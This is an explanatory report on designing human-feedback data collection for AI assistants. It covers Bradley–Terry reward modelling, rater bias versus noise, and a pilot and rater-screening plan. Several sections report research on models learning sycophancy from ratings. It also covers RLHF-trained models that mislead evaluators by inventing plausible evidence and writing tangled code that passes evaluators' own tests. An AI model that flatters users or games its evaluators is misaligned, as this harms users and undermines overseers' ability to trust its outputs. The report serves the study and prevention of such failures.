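# Designing human feedback and rater incentives for AI assistants when lasting user benefit is hard to measure

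## How human ratings train an assistant, and what they leave out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI assistant on people's judgements of its answers. Someone reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developer gathers thousands of these choices, fits a model that predicts them, and adjusts the assistant until its answers score well on that model. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the method's popularity to the success of assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The method is appealing because most people can tell a better answer from a worse one, even though nobody knows how to write down a formula for a good answer.

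But a developer wants users to be better off weeks or months later, once an answer has had its effects. Nobody can observe this lasting benefit at the time of rating. A rater, a person paid to judge an assistant's answers, can give only an immediate rating, made right after reading and before those effects occur. That rating serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters.

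Suppose a team is buying 10,000 comparisons of answers to personal-advice questions. In one, a user asks whether to quit a job to start a business. Answer A encourages the user to do it. Answer B asks about savings and proposes a trial period before the user resigns. Suppose B is better for most people who ask this question, but A is better for some. The rater has only a few minutes and a few lines of text, and cannot tell which kind of person is asking.

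### From a comparison to a trained assistant

The developer starts with a model that predicts text and fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. These examples are expensive, and for qualities like tone there is no single correct answer to imitate. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method from a statistical perspective, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain that developers turn to comparisons because choosing between two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

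The assistant produces two answers and a rater picks one. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative. Even if both answers to the question about quitting were reckless, the rater would still pick one.

The comparisons then train a reward model, which is usually a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number. The standard link between those numbers and the raters' picks is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

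$$P(B \text{ beats } A) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning; a lead of 1 gives B about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Conversely, if B wins 80% of the time, its lead must be $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39. During training, the loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's actual pick. With B ahead by 1.39, the loss is 0.22 if the rater picks B and 1.61 if the rater picks A. Training minimizes the total loss, so the scores settle where they best match all the picks taken together.

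In the last step, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer subtracts a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned starting version, because the reward model is imperfect and the assistant may otherwise learn to exploit its flaws. Liu, Shi and Sun give the exact solution to this trade-off, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting version writes A and B equally often, $\tau$ is 0.5, and B scores 1.39 higher than A, the ideal trained assistant is about sixteen times as likely to write B as A.

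Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on the comparisons. The solution above relates an answer's score to the ratio between the trained assistant's probability of giving that answer and the starting version's. DPO substitutes this ratio for the score in the Bradley–Terry formula. DPO is simpler to run, but it uses the same formula and the same rater choices, so faults in the ratings affect the assistant under either method.

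### What the formula takes for granted

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) state the assumptions that must hold for Bradley–Terry to describe human choices. Each answer to a given request has one fixed value. Each rater perceives that value plus a personal deviation, and the differences between those deviations are independent draws from the bell-shaped logistic distribution. If one rater lost her savings in a failed café and another got rich from one, the model treats any difference between them as random variation around the same two answer values.

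Real preferences often violate these assumptions. *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies Lambert's textbook says that preferences drift during and after labelling, change with framing, can be circular when the choices are complex, and have many dimensions that a score reduces to one. Even when the assumptions hold, only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. The scale therefore has no true zero, and a high score is not evidence that an answer helped anyone.

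Sun and colleagues defend the formula by arguing that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, even if their scores are wrong. The right order is enough for picking the best of several answers, but not quite enough for training with a drift penalty, where the difference between scores determines how far the assistant moves.

They also point out that the data are thin. Each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to generalise from features that many answers share. The question about quitting may come up only once in the team's 10,000, and the reward model learns something broader from the batch, such as whether answers that encourage tend to beat answers that ask about money first. A habit of judgement among the raters therefore matters far more than a mistake on any one item.

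### Four parties and three gaps

According to Lambert, a developer usually hires a data firm to recruit and manage the raters, following instructions that the firm and developer agree on. A smaller contract, worth roughly half a million dollars, might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the developer should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. The fourth party is the user, who may click a thumbs-up in the product but mostly receives the trained assistant's advice.

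A rater judges answers to someone else's request. She doesn't have her own job or savings at stake, and she can't ask the user questions. Critics of RLHF have long raised this problem, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) lists the question of whose feedback is used first among the method's problems. Liu, Shi and Sun treat the problem statistically. Raters differ in expertise, attention and values, and a developer who ignores those differences can end up with an assistant that suits the raters rather than its intended users.

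A rater judges a response within minutes, but the business it advises on may take a year to fail. Having users rate responses instead would not solve this, because they also rate before they know the outcome. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who's in Charge?* that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences, so training on them may miss users' long-term interests. Their data on Claude users' own thumbs-up ratings give some support to this concern.

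Raters' interests also differ from the developer's. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the company as a principal, who pays, and the rater as an agent, who does the work. The company cannot see how much care went into a rating, because a choice made after minutes of thought and a one-second guess look the same in the data. The paper does not assume bad faith, because tiredness and lack of expertise are enough to produce poor labels. The data companies that supply the ratings have their own interests too, and Lambert reports that some delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

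### Random error and shared bias

Ratings contain two kinds of mistakes, which call for opposite remedies. Random errors, such as those made by a rater who guesses, have no common direction. Shared bias is a mistake that most raters make in the same direction, such as preferring the more confident answer.

Suppose that all 10,000 comparisons pose the choice between encouragement and caution, and that careful raters prefer B 80% of the time. Suppose also that 40% of the labels are coin flips, following the rater model that Liu, Wang and colleagues use, in which each label is either careful or random. B's share becomes 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 68%, and its learned lead shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. Random error of this kind never reverses the lead, because coin flips pull B's share towards 50% but cannot push it past that point. Half of the coin flips match the careful label by chance, so about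 one label in five is wrong. That error rate is plausible, since Liu, Wang and colleagues cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets.

The team can repair this damage by paying for more comparisons. It needs roughly three to four times as many to establish B's lead with the same confidence, and the smaller lead also gives a weaker training signal. The repair works only if the careless picks are random. A rater who always clicks the left-hand answer does no lasting harm if the software randomizes which answer appears there. But a rater who skims and picks the warmer-sounding answer does lasting harm, because she favours A every time.

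Suppose instead that the raters read closely but most are charmed by A, so only 40% choose B. B's learned lead is now −0.41. After 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the team might still suspect a tie. After 10,000, the margin is about one point, and the 9,900 extra judgements the team paid for have made it certain of the wrong order.

| What the raters do | Share choosing B | B's learned lead | Odds after training ($\tau$ = 0.5) |
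|---|---|---|---|
| All careful, most see B's merits | 80% | 1.39 | 16 to 1 for B |
| The same, but 40% of labels are coin flips | 68% | 0.75 | 4.5 to 1 for B |
| All careful, most charmed by A | 40% | −0.41 | 2.25 to 1 for A |
| The same, but 40% of labels are coin flips | 44% | −0.24 | 1.6 to 1 for A |

The bottom two rows show that when raters share a bias, carelessness dilutes it. A bonus that makes them more attentive therefore moves the assistant further in the wrong direction. Checking raters against one another will not expose the bias, because the minority who chose B will look unreliable.

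Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain that independent errors centred on a stable preference average out as the dataset grows, but a persistent shift in one direction remains, even if every rater errs independently of the others. They hypothesise that the strain of the work causes such a shift, but have not shown that it does. The same reasoning applies to a persistent shift from any cause. It is hard to tell from the published record how often such shifts affect the data. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methods sections gave no figures for agreement between raters, and even good agreement would have ruled out only random error.

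Training can then enlarge a bias that looked small. Liu, Shi and Sun express the true usefulness of an answer as the reward model's score plus an error, and note that optimisation selects the answers whose scores most overstate their usefulness. These answers may be unlike any that raters saw, such as a pep talk more effusive than anything in the 10,000 comparisons, so a reward model can predict held-out picks very well and still score them wrongly.

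### Human ratings beside AI feedback and automatic checks

As of 2026, human raters supply only part of the training signal. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that feedback from AI judges eventually became the default. Cost is an obvious reason. He estimates that a human preference label costs 1 to 10 dollars or more and an AI label less than a cent, so the team's 10,000 comparisons would cost at least 10,000 dollars from people and under 100 from a model. Developers also have AI judges score answers against rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result instead, but no program can check advice about quitting a job.

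Sharma and colleagues, two of them at Anthropic, write that human feedback still plays a central role in the later stages of training, and Lambert says that leading laboratories treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. He also repeats a rule of thumb that human data are noisy but low in bias, while AI-generated preferences are low in noise but biased. The rule understates the bias in human data when the target is lasting benefit. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026), for instance, defines the bias of an AI judge as its departure from human preferences. By that definition, an AI judge that shared the raters' tendency to overrate answer A would count as unbiased.

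## What quick ratings reward besides benefit to the user

Before paying for 10,000 comparisons, the team should find out which biases raters are likely to share. An answer can get a good quick rating because it agrees with the user, sounds certain, looks thorough, leaves out bad news or feels comforting, or because raters don't have time to find its mistakes. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others, and researchers disagree about how much of this behaviour in assistants comes from ratings.

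### Agreement with the user

People who ask whether to quit their job often reveal the answer they hope for. If a user writes that he has finally found the courage to leave, a rater who puts herself in his place may pick the encouraging answer only because it agrees with him. Enough ratings like that can teach an assistant sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

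Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied which answers crowdworkers preferred in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each of 15,000 comparisons differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on those features predicted 71.3% of unseen choices correctly, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made crowdworkers more likely to choose an answer.

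No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Training can amplify even an effect this small. As the earlier calculation showed, it can turn a 56–44 split, or odds of about 1.3 to 1, into odds of 1.6 to 1 for the favoured answer.

The same researchers set crowdworkers a harder test with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, a user stated the false belief, one answer agreed with it persuasively, and another corrected it and explained why. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model used to train Claude 2, which had learned from a mixture of human and AI judgements, chose the false answer for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. The researchers made the test deliberately severe by using the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts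 as each false answer. But the crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and a user who does is presumably more easily won over by an answer that agrees.

Agreement is often the right response, so counting how often raters prefer it mixes deserved agreement with flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used an AI grader, which matched human labels about 92% of the time, to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. They applied it to HH-RLHF, votes by users of the public site Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one.

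| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims together | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

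Much of the preference for agreement therefore occurs where the user is right. Ties were also the most common result in all three datasets. But the last row shows that ratings of personal advice can reward agreement even when the user is wrong. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own messages, voters strongly favoured answers that backed an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly the other way. The three datasets differ in their requests and answers as well as their raters, so it is unclear which difference matters most. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the way a programme frames the rater's task is part of the explanation. They add that raters could have good reasons to favour agreement in a dataset full of valid claims, but a reward model trained on their ratings could still learn to reward agreement itself.

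In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) conclude that developers' choice of training examples contributes more to sycophancy than the preferences do. They measured sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training. One of their benchmarks scores how far a model protects the user's self-image, partly on 3,027 open-ended advice questions. The models scored between 41% and 53% before any fine-tuning, roughly 75% to 84% after fine-tuning on example answers, and 74% to 88% after training on preferences. Across three models and three benchmarks, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

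That is good evidence against treating raters as the main source of the problem, at least in those models, but it doesn't make the ratings safe. Sharma and colleagues had already noticed in 2023 that sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, and they argued that a reward model which strongly penalised it would have removed it during training. The early origin also creates a difficulty for the team, because if the starting model already tends to flatter, both answers in a pair may flatter, and a rater who dislikes flattery has nothing better to choose.

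### Confident tone, length and formatting

If a user asks whether to quit his job, answer A might tell him that he will regret it forever if he stays. Answer B might say that it depends on how many months he can live without a salary. B is less certain because the right advice depends on facts the user left out, but a hurried rater can easily mistake this uncertainty for not knowing the subject.

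In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave several models hidden instructions to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in the assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers had more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, partly because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

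Separate groups of crowdworkers scored overall quality and assertiveness, and the two scores correlated at 0.68. The correlation alone doesn't prove that raters gave confidence undeserved credit, because good answers may also sound confident, as Hosking and colleagues acknowledge. The error counts are stronger evidence because they compare the crowdworkers' judgments with more careful ones. However, the researchers made those careful judgments themselves and admit that their labels are not strictly unbiased. They also found that Llama 2 13B, which was trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models with the same rated quality. They call this finding preliminary, and it concerns only one model.

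Length is harder to judge because a longer answer may contain more that the user needs. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a model trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange wrote long responses of lower quality. In the running example, A might be a five-part launch plan with headings, and B might be three short questions. The plan looks as if more work went into it, even if every part assumes that the user can afford to resign. Formatting plausibly has a similar effect, since a rater sees the headings before reading a sentence, but this is a guess until the team has tested its own raters.

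### Bad news left out

A rater can spot a false statement by reading it, but to notice that a fact is missing, she has to think of it herself. If neither of the two answers she is comparing mentions that the user will lose the health insurance his employer provides, she may not notice the omission. If only one does, that answer is more useful but less pleasant to read, and she has to judge how much the unwelcome fact is worth to someone she has never met.

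The evidence here is indirect. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about personal conflicts, where the unwelcome answer is often that the other person has a point. The sycophantic answers were significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective, and participants rated those answers higher. The analysis was exploratory and cannot show that the omission caused the higher ratings.

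The Decoder describes one request from the study's material, in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply explained that the lack of bins means visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate. A rater who didn't know why some parks have no bins could find GPT-4o's reply reasonable.

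### Errors too costly to check

Sometimes a rater knows what to check but lacks the time to check it. Suppose answer A supports its encouragement with a statistic about how many new businesses replace their founder's salary within a year. Checking that number could take longer than the rater should spend on the whole comparison. In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested what happens when a developer trains a model on judgements made with too little time for checking.

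The experiments used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words) from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, then chose one of two answers to a question about the passage and argued for its choice. In the second, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem from APPS, a programming dataset. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the dataset's tests for that problem, which averaged 34 per problem.

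The evaluators were better qualified than many crowdworkers. For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 people through the freelance site Upwork and kept 35 after a training round. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20 recruits, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering with Python experience. Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own test cases. They earned 3 dollars instead of 1.50 for a correct verdict in the reading task, and up to 9 dollars for a confident correct verdict on a program. They judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing whether the model had produced each one before or after reinforcement learning.

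The researchers trained a reading model in two ways, once with a reward model that imitated human verdicts on this kind of argument and once with a reward model that had learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they lacked enough human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This substitute correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as two humans' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

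| Result | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

In all three set-ups, the models became better at winning approval, but their correctness barely changed. After training on the task-specific reward, evaluators judged two-option questions less accurately than chance. Evaluators used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after the models' training, and on programs they spent slightly longer afterwards (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain their poorer judgment. The decline was widespread, with between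 71% and 90% of evaluators getting worse, depending on the set-up.

The outputs suggest how this happened. The trained reading models made up more plausible evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators struggled to follow, so they relied on their own few tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One incorrect program from the trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's attempt.

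Wen and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning itself makes models more misleading. They repeated the training with a better reward, given only for correct answers or programs that passed all the tests, and evaluators judged outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose this time, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted grew much less than under the original rewards. The original problem therefore came mostly from the gap between what the rewards measured and what was correct, rather than from the training method.

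The control is easier to interpret for programming than for reading. In the reading task, the better reward did not depend on the quality of the argument, so the model's explanations stayed unconvincing and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. Part of the improvement may therefore come from weaker arguments rather than from greater honesty. In programming, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the results better.

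Giving raters more time may help, but it isn't guaranteed to solve the problem. The people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reading reward had no time limit, and training on their verdicts still made wrong answers more persuasive.

These percentages are 2024 results from models with about seven billion parameters and shouldn't be applied to a 2026 assistant. The experiment also doesn't measure advice, which has no answer key. The work by Yang and colleagues complicates any general claim that preference training is what corrupts a model, but it doesn't test this claim, because their benchmarks measure how models behave and not whether people can catch the errors. The mechanism that Wen and colleagues describe carries over best. If raters reliably miss a kind of mistake, training a model on their approval won't teach it to stop making that mistake.

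### Comfort that brings users back

Answer A could end by telling the user that he can come back whenever he doubts himself. That is kind in a single conversation, but it harms him if he returns every evening for reassurance and stops discussing the plan with his wife or anyone who runs a business. A rater who sees only one evening's conversation can't observe that harm.

The best experiments on how comfort affects people are by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. Their 2025 preprint reported two experiments with 1,604 participants, and the 2026 version in *Science* added a third, bringing the total to 2,405. In two of the three, with 804 and 801 participants, people imagined themselves in the place of someone whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict. They read an AI-written reply that either backed them or agreed with the community. In the other experiment, 800 people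 recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds of chat with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Participants in all three experiments then gave ratings on seven-point scales.

| Difference after sycophantic replies | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right (points out of 7) | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
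| Willingness to repair the relationship (points out of 7) | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first imagined-conflict experiment and the live chat, they also trusted the sycophantic model 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. In letters to the other person in the conflict, half of participants apologised or admitted fault after a sycophantic reply, compared with 75% after a non-sycophantic one. A warm or machine-like style made no significant difference to people's sense of being right or their willingness to make amends, so the team can't solve the problem by asking for a cooler tone.

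Of the evidence here, this comes closest to showing that the answer people rate higher can leave them worse off, but it has limits. The non-sycophantic replies disapproved of the participant, so part of the gap may come from criticism prompting apologies rather than flattery preventing them. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because readers often took neutral replies as approval. The effects were much smaller in the live chat than in the imagined conflicts, and nobody independent had established that the live chat participants were in the wrong. Willingness to apologise was measured only minutes later, so it is an early sign of whether a friendship might be repaired.

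The evidence on dependence is weaker than the title of the *Science* paper implies, because the researchers measured whether people said they wanted to return, and people also want to return to good advisers. For longer effects, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, review work by others, including a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. They also cite studies in which AI companions reduced chronic loneliness. Denton and colleagues argue that a quick rating can reflect the relief a user feels but not a later loss of skill or friends, though they do not claim that training on short-term ratings is the only cause of the harms they describe.

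### The case for taking people at their word

Quick judgements carry a lot of information, which is a reasonable argument for leaving the ratings alone. When Hosking and colleagues included answers that belonged to a different question, crowdworkers marked them down more than 97% of the time. Six of the ten types of error they examined lowered the overall scores, including factual mistakes, although these lowered scores much less than refusing to answer did. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers mostly preferred the truth, and the preference for agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured was often largest where agreement was deserved.

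A developer who decides that users are wrong about what is good for them is being paternalistic, and may be imposing its own caution. Some people would rather start a business and fail than spend ten years wondering whether it would have worked. Even the research relies on contestable judgements about benefit, since a participant who refuses to apologise may occasionally be right.

In response to this objection, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that developers offer at least one opt-in mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. In this mode, the assistant may challenge users and would briefly explain its reasons, and users could overrule it or switch it off. The researchers concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. They also note that users complained when an assistant was too affirming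 and again when it became cold, and they cite OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates as a sign that the problem is real.

Even with an optional mode, developers must decide how to train the default assistant, which still learns from somebody's ratings. A paid rater only guesses what the user would want, so correcting for her habits doesn't override anything he has said he wants. That objection is stronger when the ratings come from users themselves.

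The second distinction is between giving someone information and choosing his goals. The user who asks about quitting presumably wants the business to survive. If he learned that an answer had won because it invented a statistic or left out the insurance, he probably wouldn't want the developer to act on his preference for it. Correcting the ratings for false confidence, hidden errors and omitted facts therefore serves the goal he already has, whereas rewarding an answer that told everyone to stay employed would replace his goal with the developer's. Answer B avoids this because it leaves the decision with him.

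The paternalism objection therefore holds for values and tolerance for risk, but mostly not for facts. The hard cases are those where people know they want comfort. For example, someone who asks only for encouragement the night before his first sales meeting should probably get it.

### Which requests to worry about

Quick ratings work well when the rater can see what determines an answer's value, and badly when that is hidden or hasn't happened yet.

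| Request | What decides whether the answer helps | Can a rater see it within minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| Make this resignation letter friendlier | The wording | Yes |
| Summarise this one-page notice | Accuracy against a short text | Yes, if she reads the notice |
| Write a program for this problem | Whether it works on unusual inputs | Only with thorough tests |
| Explain this long contract | Accuracy against a long text | Rarely |
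| Was I wrong to shout at my brother? | The brother's side, and what happens next | No |
| Should I quit my job to start a business? | Savings, customers and the following year | No |
| Tell me again that I did the right thing | The effect of many such conversations | No |

Anderson and colleagues describe immediate preference as a reasonable target for summarising, coding and retrieving information. That is too generous for coding when people check the programs by hand. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, human approval of programs rose by 14.3 points with almost no gain in correctness. The subject of a request matters less than whether the rater can check the answer and whether the reader would enjoy a particular reply.

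For the same reason, the team shouldn't treat all 10,000 of its personal-advice questions the same way. Ordinary ratings will do for the many that resemble the resignation letter. The problems mostly arise with requests for approval of a plan, a judgement on a quarrel or repeated reassurance, and with any answer whose key facts the rater can't confirm.

### A pilot to run before buying

A pilot with about 200 pairs of answers can show how much these mechanisms affect the actual raters under the actual time limit.

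1. Sort a sample of real requests by the table above. Note also whether each user's claim or plan looks sound, doubtful or impossible to judge from what he wrote. Raters who always favour agreement will look excellent if every user in the sample happens to be right.
2. Write 40 pairs for each of five tests: agreement, tone, length and formatting, omitted bad news, and hidden errors. The two answers in a pair should differ in that respect only. For tone, length and formatting, keep the advice identical, so that neither answer deserves to win. For the other three, make one answer clearly worse, for instance by deleting the sentence about insurance.
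3. Ask two people who know the subject to judge the pairs with no time limit and with access to sources. Drop any pair on which they disagree about which answer is better, or whether either is.
4. Give the remaining pairs to five ordinary raters each, under the planned instructions, pay and deadline. Don't tell them what the pilot is testing, and randomise which answer appears first.
5. Let an existing reward model pick its favourite from many attempts at a few dozen requests, and have the experts and the raters judge those favourites too. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that mistakes become harder to spot once a model has trained on approval, so ordinary answers give too rosy a picture.

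The 200 pairs require 1,000 judgements, which would cost 1,000 to 10,000 dollars or more at Lambert's prices and would also take up experts' time. Because the five people judging a pair tend to make the same mistake, the margin of error for each test's 200 judgements is between 7 and 15 percentage points. This is precise enough to detect a serious bias but not to measure a slight one.

Suppose raters choose the more confident version of identical advice 62% of the time. The learned lead is then 0.49, and with $\tau$ at 0.5 the ideal trained assistant would be about 2.7 times as likely to write the confident version. If most raters also choose the answer without the insurance warning, more comparisons of that kind will teach the assistant to leave such warnings out. The team should then change the raters, the question or the help raters get, and rerun the failed tests, before ordering the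 full batch. A pilot like this can't measure dependence, which builds up over many conversations, so part of the budget should go to following up with users later.

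## Choosing the raters, the form of the question and the help they get

If the pilot shows that raters overlook a missing insurance warning, the team can hire different raters, change the question or help raters see what is missing. Some of these changes reduce only random error, so the team needs to know which kind of error each change reduces before paying for it.

### Crowd workers, contractors, experts and users

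Crowd workers take short tasks from an online marketplace, sometimes for very little pay. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) describes an evaluation in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk earned one cent per comparison, and the majority of three workers decided each result. To earn even $6 an hour at that rate, a worker would have to finish a comparison every six seconds, which is too little time to read two answers.

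Trained contractors work for a data firm, often for weeks or months. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) reports interviews with journalists who do this work on Outlier, a platform owned by the data firm Scale AI. One rates real, anonymised chats in half-hour blocks and looks up scientific facts. Several compared the work to spot-checking an article for wrong names and figures. A rater like this would probably catch answer A's invented statistic about new businesses but could still overlook a missing insurance warning.

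Domain experts know what a good answer should contain, but they are slow. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's contractors reviewed code written by ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. At that pace, 10,000 comparisons would take more than 8,000 hours. Even these contractors sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library. It isn't obvious who the expert is for the question about quitting, because an accountant knows about tax and a career adviser knows about hiring, but neither knows whether this user can live with the risk.

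The user does know that, and he knows his savings. But he rates the advice before seeing its results, and Chatbot Arena's voters showed how readily people reward agreement with their own messages. Lambert mentions a question inspired by the researcher John Schulman, whether the person who writes a request should also judge the answers. Separating the two roles may reduce sycophancy, but it loses what only the user knows and makes long conversations impractical to rate as they happen.

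| | What they can see | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Wording, tone, obvious mistakes | Lowest, sometimes cents per comparison | Skimming, then choosing by warmth or length |
| Trained contractors | Also facts that a search can confirm | About 17 to 35 dollars an hour for the journalists | Missing what neither answer mentions |
| Domain experts | Omissions and hidden errors in their own field | Highest, in time as well as pay | Judging outside their field, or imposing their profession's caution |
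| Users | Their own circumstances and wishes | Almost nothing per rating | Favouring agreement, and judging too early |

### Screening applicants

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern that many later programmes follow. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI gave applicants a screening test, partly because some requests were controversial or sensitive, and hired those who did well. It then trained them on the project, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

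Recent datasets also require raters to have qualifications for particular subjects. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 raters. Science questions went to people with relevant degrees, code to people who had worked as software engineers, and requests in other languages to fluent speakers. Raters on general tasks had to flag and skip anything that required coding. The advice team could copy that rule and let raters skip questions about pensions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes the checks behind Community Alignment, Meta's five-country dataset, which included a training phase for all 3,603 annotators, attention tests and human audits of their written explanations.

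A screening test catches only the faults it tests for. *HREF* (2024), an evaluation of how well models follow instructions, tested 50 crowd workers with degrees and near-perfect approval records and hired 16. Applicants had to judge at least nine of ten easy pairs of answers correctly. Someone guessing has about a 1% chance of passing, but someone swayed by confident answers can easily pass, because the better answer in an easy pair usually sounds better too.

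The team should therefore build its test from the pilot pairs in which experts agreed that one answer hid an error or left out bad news. With 20 such pairs and a pass mark of 14, about 91% of applicants who are right 80% of the time would pass, compared with fewer than 1% of those who are right 40% of the time. If hardly anyone passes, the bias is common across the labour pool, and the team will have to change the question or the help raters get instead.

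A developer should also reserve some raters for testing the finished assistant and keep their ratings out of its training data. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper, calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who labelled its training data, because the model may have learned to exploit quirks in their labelling.

### What agreement between raters measures

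Developers usually report quality as agreement between raters, using either the percentage of items on which two raters make the same choice or Cohen's kappa. Kappa corrects for chance, so 0 means no more agreement than chance would give and 1 means perfect agreement. If two raters match 73% of the time when chance would give 50%, their kappa is (0.73 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.46. The HelpSteer datasets use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements about the strength of a preference more than small ones, so their values don't translate directly into percentages.

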